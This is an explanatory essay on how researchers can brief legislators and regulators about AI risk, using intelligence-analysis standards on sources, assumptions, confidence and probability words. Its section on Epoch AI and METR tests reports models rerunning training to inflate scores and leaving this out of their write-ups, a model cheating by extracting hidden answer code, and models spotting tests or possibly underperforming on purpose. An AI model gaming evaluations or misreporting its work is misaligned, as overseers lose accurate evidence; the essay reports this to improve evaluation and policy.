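A legislator's staff decide much of what the legislator sees. In the US, they sometimes have little instruction. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says staffers come to him knowing only that their boss "wants to do something on AI", according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. Noveck (2025) told a House hearing that committee staffs are about 40% smaller than in 1980. In Akash and hath's *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, Akash, who was working on projects at the Center for AI Safety, recalls 50 to 70 meetings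 with staffers in May and June 2023. They asked how many companies build frontier AI and whether he had draft legislation. He had neither a bill nor, at first, a one-page summary, and later wished he had brought both. Writing a bill is advocacy, so a researcher who wants to stick to analysis can bring the summary and a list of the choices any bill would have to make.

Staffers are also the best people to ask whether a briefing makes sense. García Martínez found them more willing than their bosses to say what they did not understand. Akash warns that staffers are supposed to be kind to visitors, so he gave their thanks less weight than further questions or introductions to colleagues.

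When a regulator drafts guidance, the legislature has already set the goal and she has to put it into words. She needs definitions, borderline cases and examples, with evidence strong enough to withstand a challenge from a company's lawyers. She may know the subject well but have few colleagues who do. The AI Office had 140 staff, 40 of them working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Stan puts the unit that evaluates models at 36. Outsiders have called for far more. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, and Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* quotes Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, who wanted at least 200 in the safety and compliance units alone.

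Despite these numbers, a researcher need not write for beginners. On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its new powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for developers whose models pose systemic risk. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies, thought the Office had prepared well. So the Office probably lacks time more than knowledge. A researcher can save its staff time by stating which part of the guidance her finding affects and by sending the method and data in a form that one specialist can check quickly.

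Intelligence analysts and AI campaigners have said little about standards committees, so the needs described here are inferred from the committees' task. The committees have to turn a general duty, such as the AI Act's requirement that high-risk systems be accurate, into steps that a company can follow and an assessor can check. The recruitment researcher's finding that errors change over time would give them a reason to act, but to write a requirement they would also need to know how to measure the change, on how many applications, and whether two laboratories using her method would get the same result. Many committee members work for companies that will have to follow the standard, so she should also expect questions about cost.

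### Finding out without regular access

Blackwill thought analysts should study senior policymakers as carefully as they study foreign leaders, and read everything those officials had written on their subjects. Outside researchers can do much of this from public records. Hawley's letter shows what his office wanted to know. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to the UK Parliament, Narayan (2026) responds to an MP who had asked the government whether its risk modelling for frontier AI was adequate. Researchers who work on risk modelling can now name an MP who has a question about their subject.

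Public records rarely show which options officials have already ruled out or what a junior civil servant has to finish that week, so researchers have to ask. García Martínez found that unsolicited emails worked better than she had expected and that nobody minded reminders. Her evidence comes from legislators, though, and staff who are drafting rules may be less free to talk. Barry and colleagues write that desk officers often formulate the options from which senior officials choose, which is a reason to contact junior officials.

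A researcher can put the following questions to the official or a staffer, or answer them from the record, before she starts writing:

- What does this person have to produce? A vote, a memo, a paragraph of guidance and a test method each need different evidence. If she cannot name anything, she probably has the wrong reader.
- Which choices are still open? She should drop findings that bear only on choices already made, even if they are her best work.
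- What does the reader already know, and who told them? The answer decides where her explanation starts and which claims she has to address. At the UK's technology department, industry voices outnumbered others by 8.7 to 1 in ministers' meetings about AI, according to lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, a count by collaborators of ControlAI from official records. A reader in that position has probably heard the companies' case and needs to know where the evidence differs from it.
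- Who will use the briefing next? If a staffer will pass it to a legislator, the main point has to survive retelling. If a regulator will cite it, the method has to survive a hostile expert.
- How long will the decision last? A yearly review can rest on this year's models. A standard that will apply for years needs evidence about what is likely to stay true as models change, or a warning that nobody has any.
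- What would the reader lose by not reading it? Blackwill skipped the Estimates because the answer was nothing. If the answer is the same here, the researcher should change the question before she spends time improving the prose.

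## Turning a test result into a judgment

In November 2026, California officials recommended creating a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Whoever drafts that rule will want to know how much AI research today's models can do without people. No single test measures this, so researchers have to infer an answer from the results of particular models on particular tasks.

ODNI's tradecraft standards in ICD 203 require intelligence analysts to describe the sources behind a judgment, separate information from assumptions and judgments, assess alternative explanations, and name the signs that would change the judgment. ODNI wrote the standards with reports on foreign powers in mind, but all four requirements also suit tests of AI models.

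### What Epoch AI tested

In October 2026, Epoch AI published a test of whether two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, could invent a new post-training technique, meaning a way to improve a model after its main training run. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reports the result in full, and Owen and Bye (2026) summarise it under the same title. Each model had 3,000 hours of AI chip time and no internet access, and its technique had to beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI then compared the technique with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published SDPO too recently for either model to know about it.

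The score measures how much of the gain from SDPO, the human method, a new technique achieves. If the existing technique scored 50 points on some test and SDPO scored 60, a new technique that scored 51.5 would get 15%. GPT-5.6 Sol got 15% and Claude Fable 5 got 2%.

Sol's method made training much slower, so Epoch AI compared the methods after similar amounts of time and counted only the gains that came from the method itself. On a more generous reading, Sol would have got 35%.

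Both models had also repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make a weak method look better. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model in training). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. An official who had read only the write-ups would have thought that both models had succeeded.

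### Describing the source

ODNI lists factors that can affect a source's quality, including its age, completeness, access, motives, possible bias and possible deception. To judge a test result, an official needs to know which model version the testers used, what tools and budget they gave it, how often they ran it, and whether the developer had a say in what they published.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, disclosed in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that it had signed a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. METR did not change its conclusions after that review, but it noted that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on private information. A briefing that cites the evaluation should mention both facts, which takes one sentence.

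The same evaluation shows how much a figure can depend on the testers' rules. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR had to decide how to count those attempts, and the estimate changed with the decision:

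| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | about 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR can measure reliably |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models based on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A researcher who wrote "METR found a time horizon of 11 hours and therefore judged the risk to be low" would be reporting a real finding and a real judgment, but the "therefore" would be wrong because the judgment did not depend on the finding.

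A source description should also cover how much results vary. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Ren, 2026) compared seven ways of improving AI agents on six models. The methods typically differed by a few percentage points, which was less than the difference between two runs of the same method. Ren studied prompts and other add-ons rather than training techniques, so the result may not transfer exactly. Even so, a careful researcher would not tell an official that Sol is a better scientist than Fable 5 on the basis of one task where Sol scored 15% and Fable 5 scored 2%.

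*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of fairness in AI hiring tools and found that 75% of the time the results came without any estimate of variability. Its example is a common US test, which treats hiring as unfair if any group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's. A tool that averages 85% passes, but if its results vary more around that average, the chance that it falls below 80% in a particular case can rise by more than 60%. The researcher who measured errors in recruitment software should therefore report the spread as well as the average.

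### Three assumptions behind most AI evaluations

ODNI requires analysts to state an assumption when it is the "linchpin" of an argument or fills an important gap in the information, and to explain what happens to the judgment if the assumption is wrong. Arguments from AI evaluations usually need at least three assumptions: that the testers drew out what the model could do, that the model behaved as it would outside a test, and that the test resembles the use in question.

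Elicitation is testers' effort to draw out a model's abilities. It depends partly on the scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions, because a poor scaffold can make an able model fail. In another 2026 study, AI agents worked on research questions whose answers were not yet public. The agents did the engineering, but the researchers behind the questions rejected the results. Two thirds of the coauthors surveyed before the experiment thought the scaffold's limits might explain a failed run, according to R&D World. So the team repeated one experiment with a different scaffold and a stronger version of Sol, and saw nearly every failure again. That makes a poor scaffold a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because someone may later build a much better one.

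A model may also behave differently because it is taking a test. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes, so testers could miss dangerous abilities. A model might even do badly on purpose. When METR assessed GPT-5 in 2025, it had an AI system review the model's reasoning for signs of this and sent OpenAI a checklist of questions. Both steps made METR more confident in its results, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

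Epoch AI's study gives fairly reassuring evidence that the models were not hiding their ability. Both recognised that rerunning the training would inflate their scores, and both did it anyway. A model that wanted to hide its ability would have had little reason to do this. The same inference would be weaker in a test of, say, cyberattacks, where a model might expect a high score to delay its release.

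The last assumption is that the test resembles how the system will be used. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the failure of pre-release tests to predict a system's usefulness or risk in practice, and they note that tests often seem to overstate usefulness. Hong (2026) gives an example in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* When Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, none met the standard it sets for employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

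For the California official, though, the test may understate how much models can contribute to AI research. Epoch AI's models had to work alone, while researchers at AI companies work alongside models and correct them. Owen and Bye note that AI can already do software engineering for AI research, create datasets and optimise a measure that people have defined. A model that cannot finish a project alone could still speed one up a great deal. If the cap covers only research done without people, it will not limit that kind of use, and the briefing should say so.

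A test can also go out of date. By the time Epoch AI finished writing, newer models had come out that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning it. The task could no longer show whether a new model can invent something, so Epoch AI will need a new one. In the full title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR warns that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. A briefing written in December 2026 should therefore name the models that Epoch AI tested, because "current AI" would mislead.

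### Other explanations for the same result

ODNI wants analysts to assess plausible alternatives, especially when a judgment is very uncertain or when an unlikely event would have serious effects. The 15% and 2% figures have at least four possible explanations, the most obvious being that the models lack good ideas.

The agents may have ideas and carry them out badly. This has good support, because the newer models probably knew how SDPO worked and still could not match it. The agents in the other study also managed their work poorly. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, just after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Another spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days and could not use the roughly 100 hours it had left.

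The comparison may set too high a standard, because Epoch AI measured the models against a method that had worked well enough to be published. Human researchers also try many ideas that fail, and hardly anyone publishes those. So achieving 15% of SDPO's gain does not mean that a model is 15% as good as a typical researcher, and it may be closer to one than the figure suggests.

Or the models may be inventive mainly where they can easily check their ideas. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on the forum LessWrong, covers a contest to train an image-recognition model as quickly as possible. Two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, mostly saved time by shortening the training schedule, while Fable introduced new ideas. The testers ran each solution 200 times, so luck is unlikely to explain the results. The AI company Prime Intellect set up a similar contest with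 a small language model, in which agents had to beat a baseline of 3,290 training steps. The agents also knew that a better method existed, which human inventors seldom know.

Which explanation is right matters to an official because each leads to a different forecast. Better scaffolds could fix poor execution within weeks, without a new model, but a lack of ideas would probably take longer to fix. If models are good wherever feedback is easy to get, the first parts of AI research to run without people will be those with a clear score.

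### Signs that would change the judgment

ICD 203 calls for "indicators", things that would change a judgment if someone detected them. For a judgment about AI research, one useful indicator would be a model matching a human method it had never seen. Another would be the same model doing much better with a new scaffold. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* announces plans to repeat its tests regularly, and Owen and Bye intend to repeat theirs, so a researcher can tell an official who is likely to see these indicators and roughly where they will appear.

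One way to detect AI speeding up AI research is to watch for faster progress in the models themselves. But METR (2026) points out in a July note that this is a lagging measure, because the speed-up shows only after a developer has built the better model. An official who wants a warning before then needs to watch what goes into the research, such as how much of the work people still do.

Without an explanation, officials could also easily misread a drop in reported incidents as good news. METR took some comfort from how easy Sol's cheating was to see, since it suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse behaviour. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because the models could have learned to avoid detection.

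### The argument written out

For the official drafting the cap, the researcher could set out the argument like this:

- Finding: In a test that Epoch AI published in October 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the gain from a recent human training method, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access.
- Assumptions: The testers drew out most of what the models could do. The models tried to do well. Inventing one training method is a fair guide to AI research in general. If a better scaffold would have raised the scores a lot, this test no longer supports the judgment.
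- Judgment: It is very unlikely that models of this generation could match good human researchers on a whole project, from idea to tested result, without people.
- Alternatives: The models may be better than the scores suggest, because Epoch AI compared them with an unusually successful method. They may already be able to work alone on narrow problems with a clear score.
- Signs: The judgment would change if a model matched a human method it had not seen, or if a new scaffold greatly raised the scores of an existing model.

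The judgment covers only the models that Epoch AI tested and others of their generation, so it is narrower than "AI cannot automate AI research". The researcher may also have to address newer models, since under ICD 203, analysts should not avoid difficult judgments for fear of being wrong. She can do that in a separate judgment, with its own assumption about how fast models have improved since the test.

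### Confidence

Likelihood is how probable something is, while confidence is how good the evidence and reasoning behind the judgment are. For example, if a coin has landed heads in half of 10,000 tosses, the chance of heads on the next toss is 50%, and the evidence for that is excellent. For a bent coin that nobody has tossed, 50% may still be the best estimate, but ten tosses could change it a lot. An official deciding whether to wait for more research needs to know the confidence as well as the likelihood.

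ODNI allows analysts to base their confidence in a judgment on the logic and evidence behind it, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on their own understanding of the topic. It forbids them to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" is hard to interpret because a reader may take "high" and "unlikely" as two positions on one scale.

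Confusing statements like these frustrated senior officials so much that in 2013 Robert Cardillo, a deputy director of national intelligence, ordered separate statements of probability and confidence in the President's Daily Brief and in National Intelligence Council papers. ODNI wrote the separation into ICD 203 in 2015. This account comes from a National Intelligence University research note that drew on information up to April 2019 and was later released by ODNI (2024).

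According to the note, the confusion continued for several reasons. The 2007 version of ICD 203 required a level of confidence without defining the levels. Most agencies settled on high, moderate and low but used different criteria. All of them looked mainly at the quality of the sources, but some also considered how many assumptions an analyst had made, how hard the question was, or whether someone might be deceiving them. So two agencies with the same evidence could report different levels. Analysts also seem to have defaulted to "moderate" for most papers, so readers learned very little from the label.

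The idea of confidence levels also has a problem, because likelihood and confidence are separate but the same evidence affects both. In the note's example, which uses two invented countries, an analyst could plausibly write that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia, with moderate confidence. It makes no sense to write that Sylvania will almost certainly invade, with low confidence, because nobody with poor evidence should be almost certain. The note suggests improving the guidance on the levels, making them more rigorous, replacing them, or leaving them unchanged. It also calls for more study of whether they are useful at all.

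Risk scientists use something similar. Wilson and colleagues recommend giving a probability along with a rating of the knowledge behind it as strong, moderate or weak. They report some consensus among specialists that this conveys uncertainty better than other methods. They also warn against treating the rating as a grade for the quality of the work, because a careful study with little data still produces weak knowledge.

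Given the record of confidence labels in intelligence, a researcher should explain the reasons for her confidence and treat the label as optional. An official who remembers the reasons will know what the evidence lacks, even if he forgets the label. After the judgment about AI research, she could write: "We have moderate confidence in this judgment. Two research teams reached similar results on different tasks, and one of them repeated an experiment with different tools. Each team tried only a few tasks, and neither has shown whether the newest models can invent a method they have not seen."

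### Why long arguments are weaker than they look

AI developers and regulators are considering "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a system is safe. A company might have to submit one before releasing a model. A safety case divides its main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, worked out how sure one can be of the main claim when there is some doubt about each smaller one.

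In one fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks, the claim is that if AI enables a new type of attack, the company will detect it and take the model offline within seven days. That depends on three steps: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff update the safety case within five more days, and the company shuts the model down within one more. Each step needs evidence and a claim that the evidence is relevant. The argument also needs a claim that the three steps together are enough, so seven parts all have to hold.

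If the seven parts are independent and each has probability *p*, the probability that all of them hold is *p*⁷. For that to be 95%, *p* must be about 0.993. Adding up the doubts gives almost the same answer, since seven doubts of 0.7% make about 5%. The probability of the whole claim falls quickly when the parts are less certain. Barrett and colleagues tried 60%, 90% and 80% for the three pieces of evidence, with some doubt about the supporting claims as well. Multiplying the probabilities gave 20% for the whole claim, and adding the doubts gave zero.

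These methods can be too pessimistic. The parts are seldom independent, because the same team and budget may be behind all of them. Thorough work also scores worse, because every extra step that carries any doubt lowers the total. Barrett and colleagues say a company can do better by supporting one claim with several different lines of evidence, or by making a more modest claim, such as that the chance of damage above a certain amount is no more than a stated figure.

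Barrett and colleagues' vocabulary may confuse an official who knows ICD 203, because they treat confidence as a probability, the degree of belief that the argument supports the claim. They compare it to the confidence of a weather forecaster who predicts sun and knows from her record that such forecasts are right 19 times out of 20. A researcher who passes on "95% confidence" from a safety case should explain that it is the developer's or evaluator's degree of belief in the argument, not a measured rate of safe operation.

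The same arithmetic is a useful check on a briefing. Suppose the researcher is 90% sure of each of her three assumptions about Epoch AI's test and treats them as independent. The chance that all three hold is then about 73%. Her judgment could still be right if an assumption fails, so suppose she gives it a 97% chance when all three hold and a 75% chance otherwise. The total probability that she is right is then about 91%. That leaves about a 9% chance that she is wrong, which she could fairly call "very unlikely" but not "almost no chance". The inputs are only her guesses, but writing them down lets someone else dispute them.

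### The Iraq estimate of 2002

A well-known failure to convey doubt is the National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, which US agencies completed in October 2002, five months before the invasion. In the main text, they expressed high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Inspectors found no stockpiles after the war. The research note that ODNI released lists this estimate among those that used confidence levels without explaining them, and describes it as one reason Congress wrote a requirement about uncertainty into the 2004 intelligence law.

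The classified estimate did record disagreement. The State Department's intelligence bureau did not accept that Iraq was clearly rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, and the estimate gave its view at length under the bureau's name. The Energy Department doubted that the aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for enriching uranium. It had the government's main experts on enrichment centrifuges, so simply counting the agencies on each side gave a misleading picture of where the expertise was.

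A few days after the estimate, the government published an unclassified version that dropped many phrases such as "we judge", so judgments looked like facts. It reported that most specialists held one view of the tubes and some held another, but not that the doubters included the department that knew most about the tubes. The Senate Intelligence Committee criticised these changes in 2004. Any briefing that will have a shorter public version faces the same risk, because people usually cut the caveats first when they shorten a text.

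Better reporting of dissent would not have corrected the whole estimate, because no agency dissented from the main judgment on chemical and biological weapons, which was also wrong. Agreement among experts is some evidence for a judgment, but the experts may all depend on the same few sources. Analysts therefore have to look for alternative explanations even when nobody is arguing for one.

### How the International AI Safety Report handles disagreement

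Bengio and colleagues had to describe disagreements among more than 100 experts and advisers in a document that governments from every side could accept. They usually present each position and then the existing evidence. On jobs, for example, some economists expect new work to make up for the losses, while others think widespread automation could leave far fewer people employed, and at lower pay. When the Report came out, early studies had found no effect on the total number of jobs, though demand for beginners in some occupations exposed to AI, such as writing, seemed to be falling.

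This is a good pattern because the official learns what each side believes and that the evidence has not settled the matter. But it leaves out how many economists hold each view, so the official cannot tell whether the profession is evenly divided or a few people disagree with the rest. It also leaves out what result would persuade one side that it was wrong.

The writers say that AI progress could plausibly slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically by 2030, and they illustrate the possibilities with four scenarios from the OECD. An official can use this range to test whether a rule would work in each case. It is less useful to someone who can prepare for only one, and the executive summary does not rank the three outcomes.

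Elsewhere the summary calls some questions uncertain, such as whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI in cybersecurity. "Uncertain" can mean that experts have no firm opinion, or that they have firm opinions that conflict. In the first case, more research may help. In the second, an official who consults one expert will get a clear answer and may not realise that another would say the opposite.

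The writers also state that the Report does not necessarily represent the views of the chair or of any individual who worked on it. That is reasonable for a joint text, but it means an official can't tell from the Report who disagrees with a particular passage.

### Reporting a split without averaging it

ICD 203 directs analysts to bring significant differences in judgment to the reader's attention, but averaging estimates can hide those differences. Suppose the researcher asks ten colleagues how likely it is that, by the end of 2027, a model will match an unseen human method on a task like Epoch AI's. Five say about 10% and five say about 70%. The average is 40%, which none of them believes. An official who sees only that number will assume that the experts broadly agree on a moderate chance.

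When forecasters see a question the same way and differ only through small errors, their average is usually better than most of the individual answers. So the researcher has to find out why her colleagues differ, and the easiest way is to ask each of them what would change their answer. If the two groups name the same thing, she has found the source of the disagreement.

The question in this case might be whether something other than the models' ability holds research back. AI as Normal Technology lists bottlenecks that could remain after agents improve, including limits on computing power and the need to collect data from real-world experiments. Owen and Bye emphasise that progress has been exceptionally fast. Both points can be accepted together, so the disagreement may be about how much weight each deserves.

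She could then write: "Of the ten researchers we asked, five put the chance at about 10%, because they expect shortages of computing power and experimental data to slow research even if models improve. The other five put it at about 70%, because models have improved quickly and their main failures look fixable. A cap that starts in 2028 would probably be early enough if the first group is right, and too late if the second is. The next test on a new task should show whether the failures are going away."

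The researcher should explain in the text how she chose her ten colleagues, because they are not a sample of the field. She should also state what they know and who employs them, because a researcher at an AI company may have seen unpublished results and may have an interest in the answer. A lone dissenter among fifty should not get half the space, but if the dissenter is the only one who has worked on the specific problem, as the Energy Department had with the tubes, the official needs to know that. If the researcher belongs to one of the two groups, she should say which.

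## Saying how likely something is

Early in 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, reviewed a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles and bring down Fidel Castro. In an evaluation quoted by the A-Mark Foundation, they wrote that the plan had a "fair" chance of ultimate success. According to the journalist Peter Wyden's history of the invasion, the officers had privately put the chance at about 30%, but they left the number out. President Kennedy approved the plan. The exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs in April, and Castro's forces defeated them within three days.

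The officers did warn that they had judged the exiles' fighting ability from second- and third-hand reports, and that success would depend on politics. Kennedy might also have gone ahead at 30%, so nobody can show that the word "fair" caused the disaster. But a reader could easily take it to mean better than even, and without the number he could not tell that the officers meant something else.

Writing about AI risk is full of vague phrases about likelihood, such as "a real risk" or "may well". Even a researcher who has worked out her judgment and the reasons for her confidence in it can mislead an official by using one of these phrases.

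### Sherman Kent's odds table

The best-known attempt to fix the meaning of such words is Sherman Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), an article for the CIA's in-house journal. Kent sat on the board that produced the agency's formal estimates. In March 1951 the board approved an estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Kent what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the planner, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

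Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a table matching phrases to odds. They started with eleven phrases, but the distinctions were finer than their evidence could support. They started again from the odds and settled on five steps: "almost certain" (about 93%), "probable" (75%), "chances about even" (50%), "probably not" (30%) and "almost certainly not" (7%). Each step had a margin of 5 to 12 percentage points on either side.

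Kent also warned readers not to overlook the chance that an unlikely event would happen. If analysts wrote that Castro was "unlikely" to shoot down an American spy plane, they meant there was about a one in four chance that he would. Similarly, an official who reads that a serious AI accident is "unlikely" may stop worrying about it, even if the writer meant a 25% chance.

He wanted analysts to use "possible" only for important events whose odds they could not estimate at all, and never to strengthen it with a modifier, as in "serious possibility" or "distinctly possible". He expected readers to take the bare word as a reason to make contingency plans, as long as analysts didn't use it so often that readers stopped paying attention to it.

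Many of Kent's colleagues disliked the idea. He called them "poets", as opposed to "mathematicians" like himself. The poets thought a writer could convey only a general sense of the odds, and one of them said Kent was giving language a false precision. Kent admitted they had one good argument, that many readers are poets too and will miss an exact meaning however carefully the writer expresses it. He gave up on an agreed vocabulary for the whole intelligence community.

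### The scales in use today

ODNI eventually did what Kent had wanted. ICD 203 gives analysts seven steps, with two sets of words to choose from:

| Term | Alternative term | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
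| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

ODNI discourages analysts from mixing the two sets in one paper, because a reader may think that "likely" and "probable" mean different things.

Other organisations have chosen different ranges for the same words. *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Witt and De Werd, 2025) sets out the scales that British, American and NATO analysts use. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) lists the main terms used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the world's governments.

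| Scale | "Unlikely" | "Likely" | "Very likely" or "highly likely" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kent, 1964 | 20–40% | 63–87% | 87–99% |
| ICD 203 | 20–45% | 55–80% | 80–95% |
| UK intelligence | 25–35% | 55–75% | 80–90% |
| NATO | 10–40% | 60–90% | over 90% |
| IPCC | under 33% | over 66% | over 90% |

An event with an 85% chance is "likely" to NATO and the IPCC, but "very likely" to American analysts and "highly likely" to British ones. An event with a 57% chance is "likely" to American and British analysts, an "even chance" to NATO and "more likely than not" to the IPCC. The British scale has gaps, so an analyst who believes the chance is 77% has no word for it. The IPCC's terms overlap, because "likely" means 66% to 100%, which includes everything that is "very likely".

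These differences matter for AI because the field has no standard scale. A briefing for the European Commission could have one writer who learned ICD 203, another who has worked on climate reports, and a reader who has never seen any scale. If they all agree that something is "likely", they may still mean different probabilities, as the members of Kent's board did.

### What readers make of the words

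Readers often don't use a scale even when they have one in front of them. Wintle and colleagues gave 924 people, mostly from Australia, eight sentences from US intelligence reports containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". One group saw only the words, a second could click a link to the ICD 203 table, a third could see the range by hovering over the word, and a fourth saw the range in brackets after the word, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)". Everyone then gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of what the writers had meant.

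The main measure was how far a person's range overlapped with the official one. If someone thinks "very unlikely" means 1–15% and the scale has 5–20%, the ranges share 10 of the 19 points they cover together, an overlap of 53%. The average overlap was 32% for words alone, 39% with the link, 40% with the mouse-over text and 66% with brackets. Fewer than half of the people who had a link clicked on it. So a key at the back of a briefing, which most organisations provide, does little good.

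Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested whether words add anything to numbers. They showed 1,202 Canadians and Americans a forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians. Some participants read "likely", some read "likely" with NATO's 60–90% beside it, and some read only "60–90%". Others saw the same three versions for "unlikely". Among people who had first seen NATO's full scale, interpretations overlapped with its ranges by 40% for words, 72% for words with numbers and 75% for numbers alone. Adding numbers to words raised the overlap, but the difference between the last two formats was not statistically significant, so a writer can keep the word beside the number for the sake of the prose.

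People who saw only words gave median estimates close to 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely", and 23% of them answered exactly 50%. The forecast was that "half" of the civilians would survive or die, and some people may have repeated the half. But in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, Collins and Mandel (2019) used a forecast about a company's shares that contained no such cue, and their participants still took "unlikely" to mean 48% on average.

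These were members of the public, who may read less carefully than an official with a decision to make. Dhami and colleagues tested 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets, who should know the words better but were reading them in a second language, as many staff at the EU's AI Office do. Their median reading of "remote chance" was 30%, although British analysts use it for chances of up to 5%. Their median for "highly unlikely", which sounds like the larger chance, was only 10%. "Realistic possibility", which means 40–50% on the British scale, had a median of 60%. "Even chance" was the only middle term they read as intended, with a median of exactly 50%.

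Dhami and colleagues tested whether pictures would be clearer. Their chart had lines linking 12 suspects to an insurgent group, and the words, darkness or thickness of each line showed how likely that suspect was to belong. Readers understood words better than thickness, and about as well as darkness. But 19% of them assumed that a darker line meant a lower probability, so a chart with shaded lines needs a key, which many readers will ignore. The team did not test numbers because intelligence agencies have been reluctant to use them.

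### The Defense Intelligence Agency's trial

*If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) describes how the US Defense Intelligence Agency tried giving likelihoods as percentages in its reports, starting in January 1976. The deputy secretary of defense had complained about vague phrases such as "it is believed". General Samuel Wilson, who took over the agency that May, thought that if weather forecasters could give numbers, analysts could too. The trial reports also graded the source material A, B or C, an early form of confidence level.

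The agency then asked 750 readers what they thought, and 128 replied. A majority liked the percentages and thought they made briefings more credible, but few liked the letters. From July 1976 the agency gave a percentage for every major judgment in its short daily reports and dropped the letters. The practice lasted until at least August 1977, and probably for another two years or so in some form.

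Marchio could not establish exactly why it ended. It lost its main supporters when the deputy secretary left office in January 1977 and Wilson left seven months later. Analysts had too little training in the method, the agency did not consistently check whether its judgments came true, and some analysts feared that a percentage would make a hunch look scientific. Readers outside the Pentagon were also less interested. In interviews with 97 writers and readers of intelligence, published in April 1977, nobody cited the numerical ratings as an example to copy. By 2015, the agency was instructing analysts, in a memo on expressing certainty, not to use percentages for likelihood.

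The trial shows that at least some officials will accept numbers. The response rate was 17%, so the replies may have come mostly from people with strong views. The agency asked readers whether they liked the numbers, but not how they interpreted them or whether the numbers changed their decisions.

### How numbers change decisions

Critics of numerical probabilities worry that they will make officials too bold, because "65%" looks more solid than "likely". *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this on 407 national security officials, most of them US military officers, and on about 3,000 members of the public online.

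In one scenario, a terrorist group holds three American aid workers, and special forces have rehearsed a rescue. Some participants read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the suspected site and that, if so, a rescue was "very likely" to get them out alive. Others read 65% and 80% instead. Participants rated their support for the mission from 1 to 7.

Stating likelihoods in numbers instead of words did not make officials bolder. Among 199 officials at Air University, support for the rescue fell from 5.33 with words to 4.52 with numbers, and support for waiting for more information rose from 3.14 to 4.11. The effect was weaker among 208 officials at the National War College, who considered a drone strike and military aid as well as the rescue. Numbers lowered their support by only 0.10 across all scenarios, which could easily be chance, but by 0.92 in the version of the rescue that the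 Air University group also saw. The evidence that numbers make officials more cautious therefore comes mainly from one scenario, though the evidence that they don't make officials bolder covers all of them.

Arithmetic could explain the drop. Anyone given 65% and 80% can multiply them to get a 52% chance of getting the hostages out. "Likely" and "very likely" can't be multiplied, and together they sound like better odds than that. Friedman and colleagues don't settle on a cause, and suggest that some people may dislike basing a decision on numbers.

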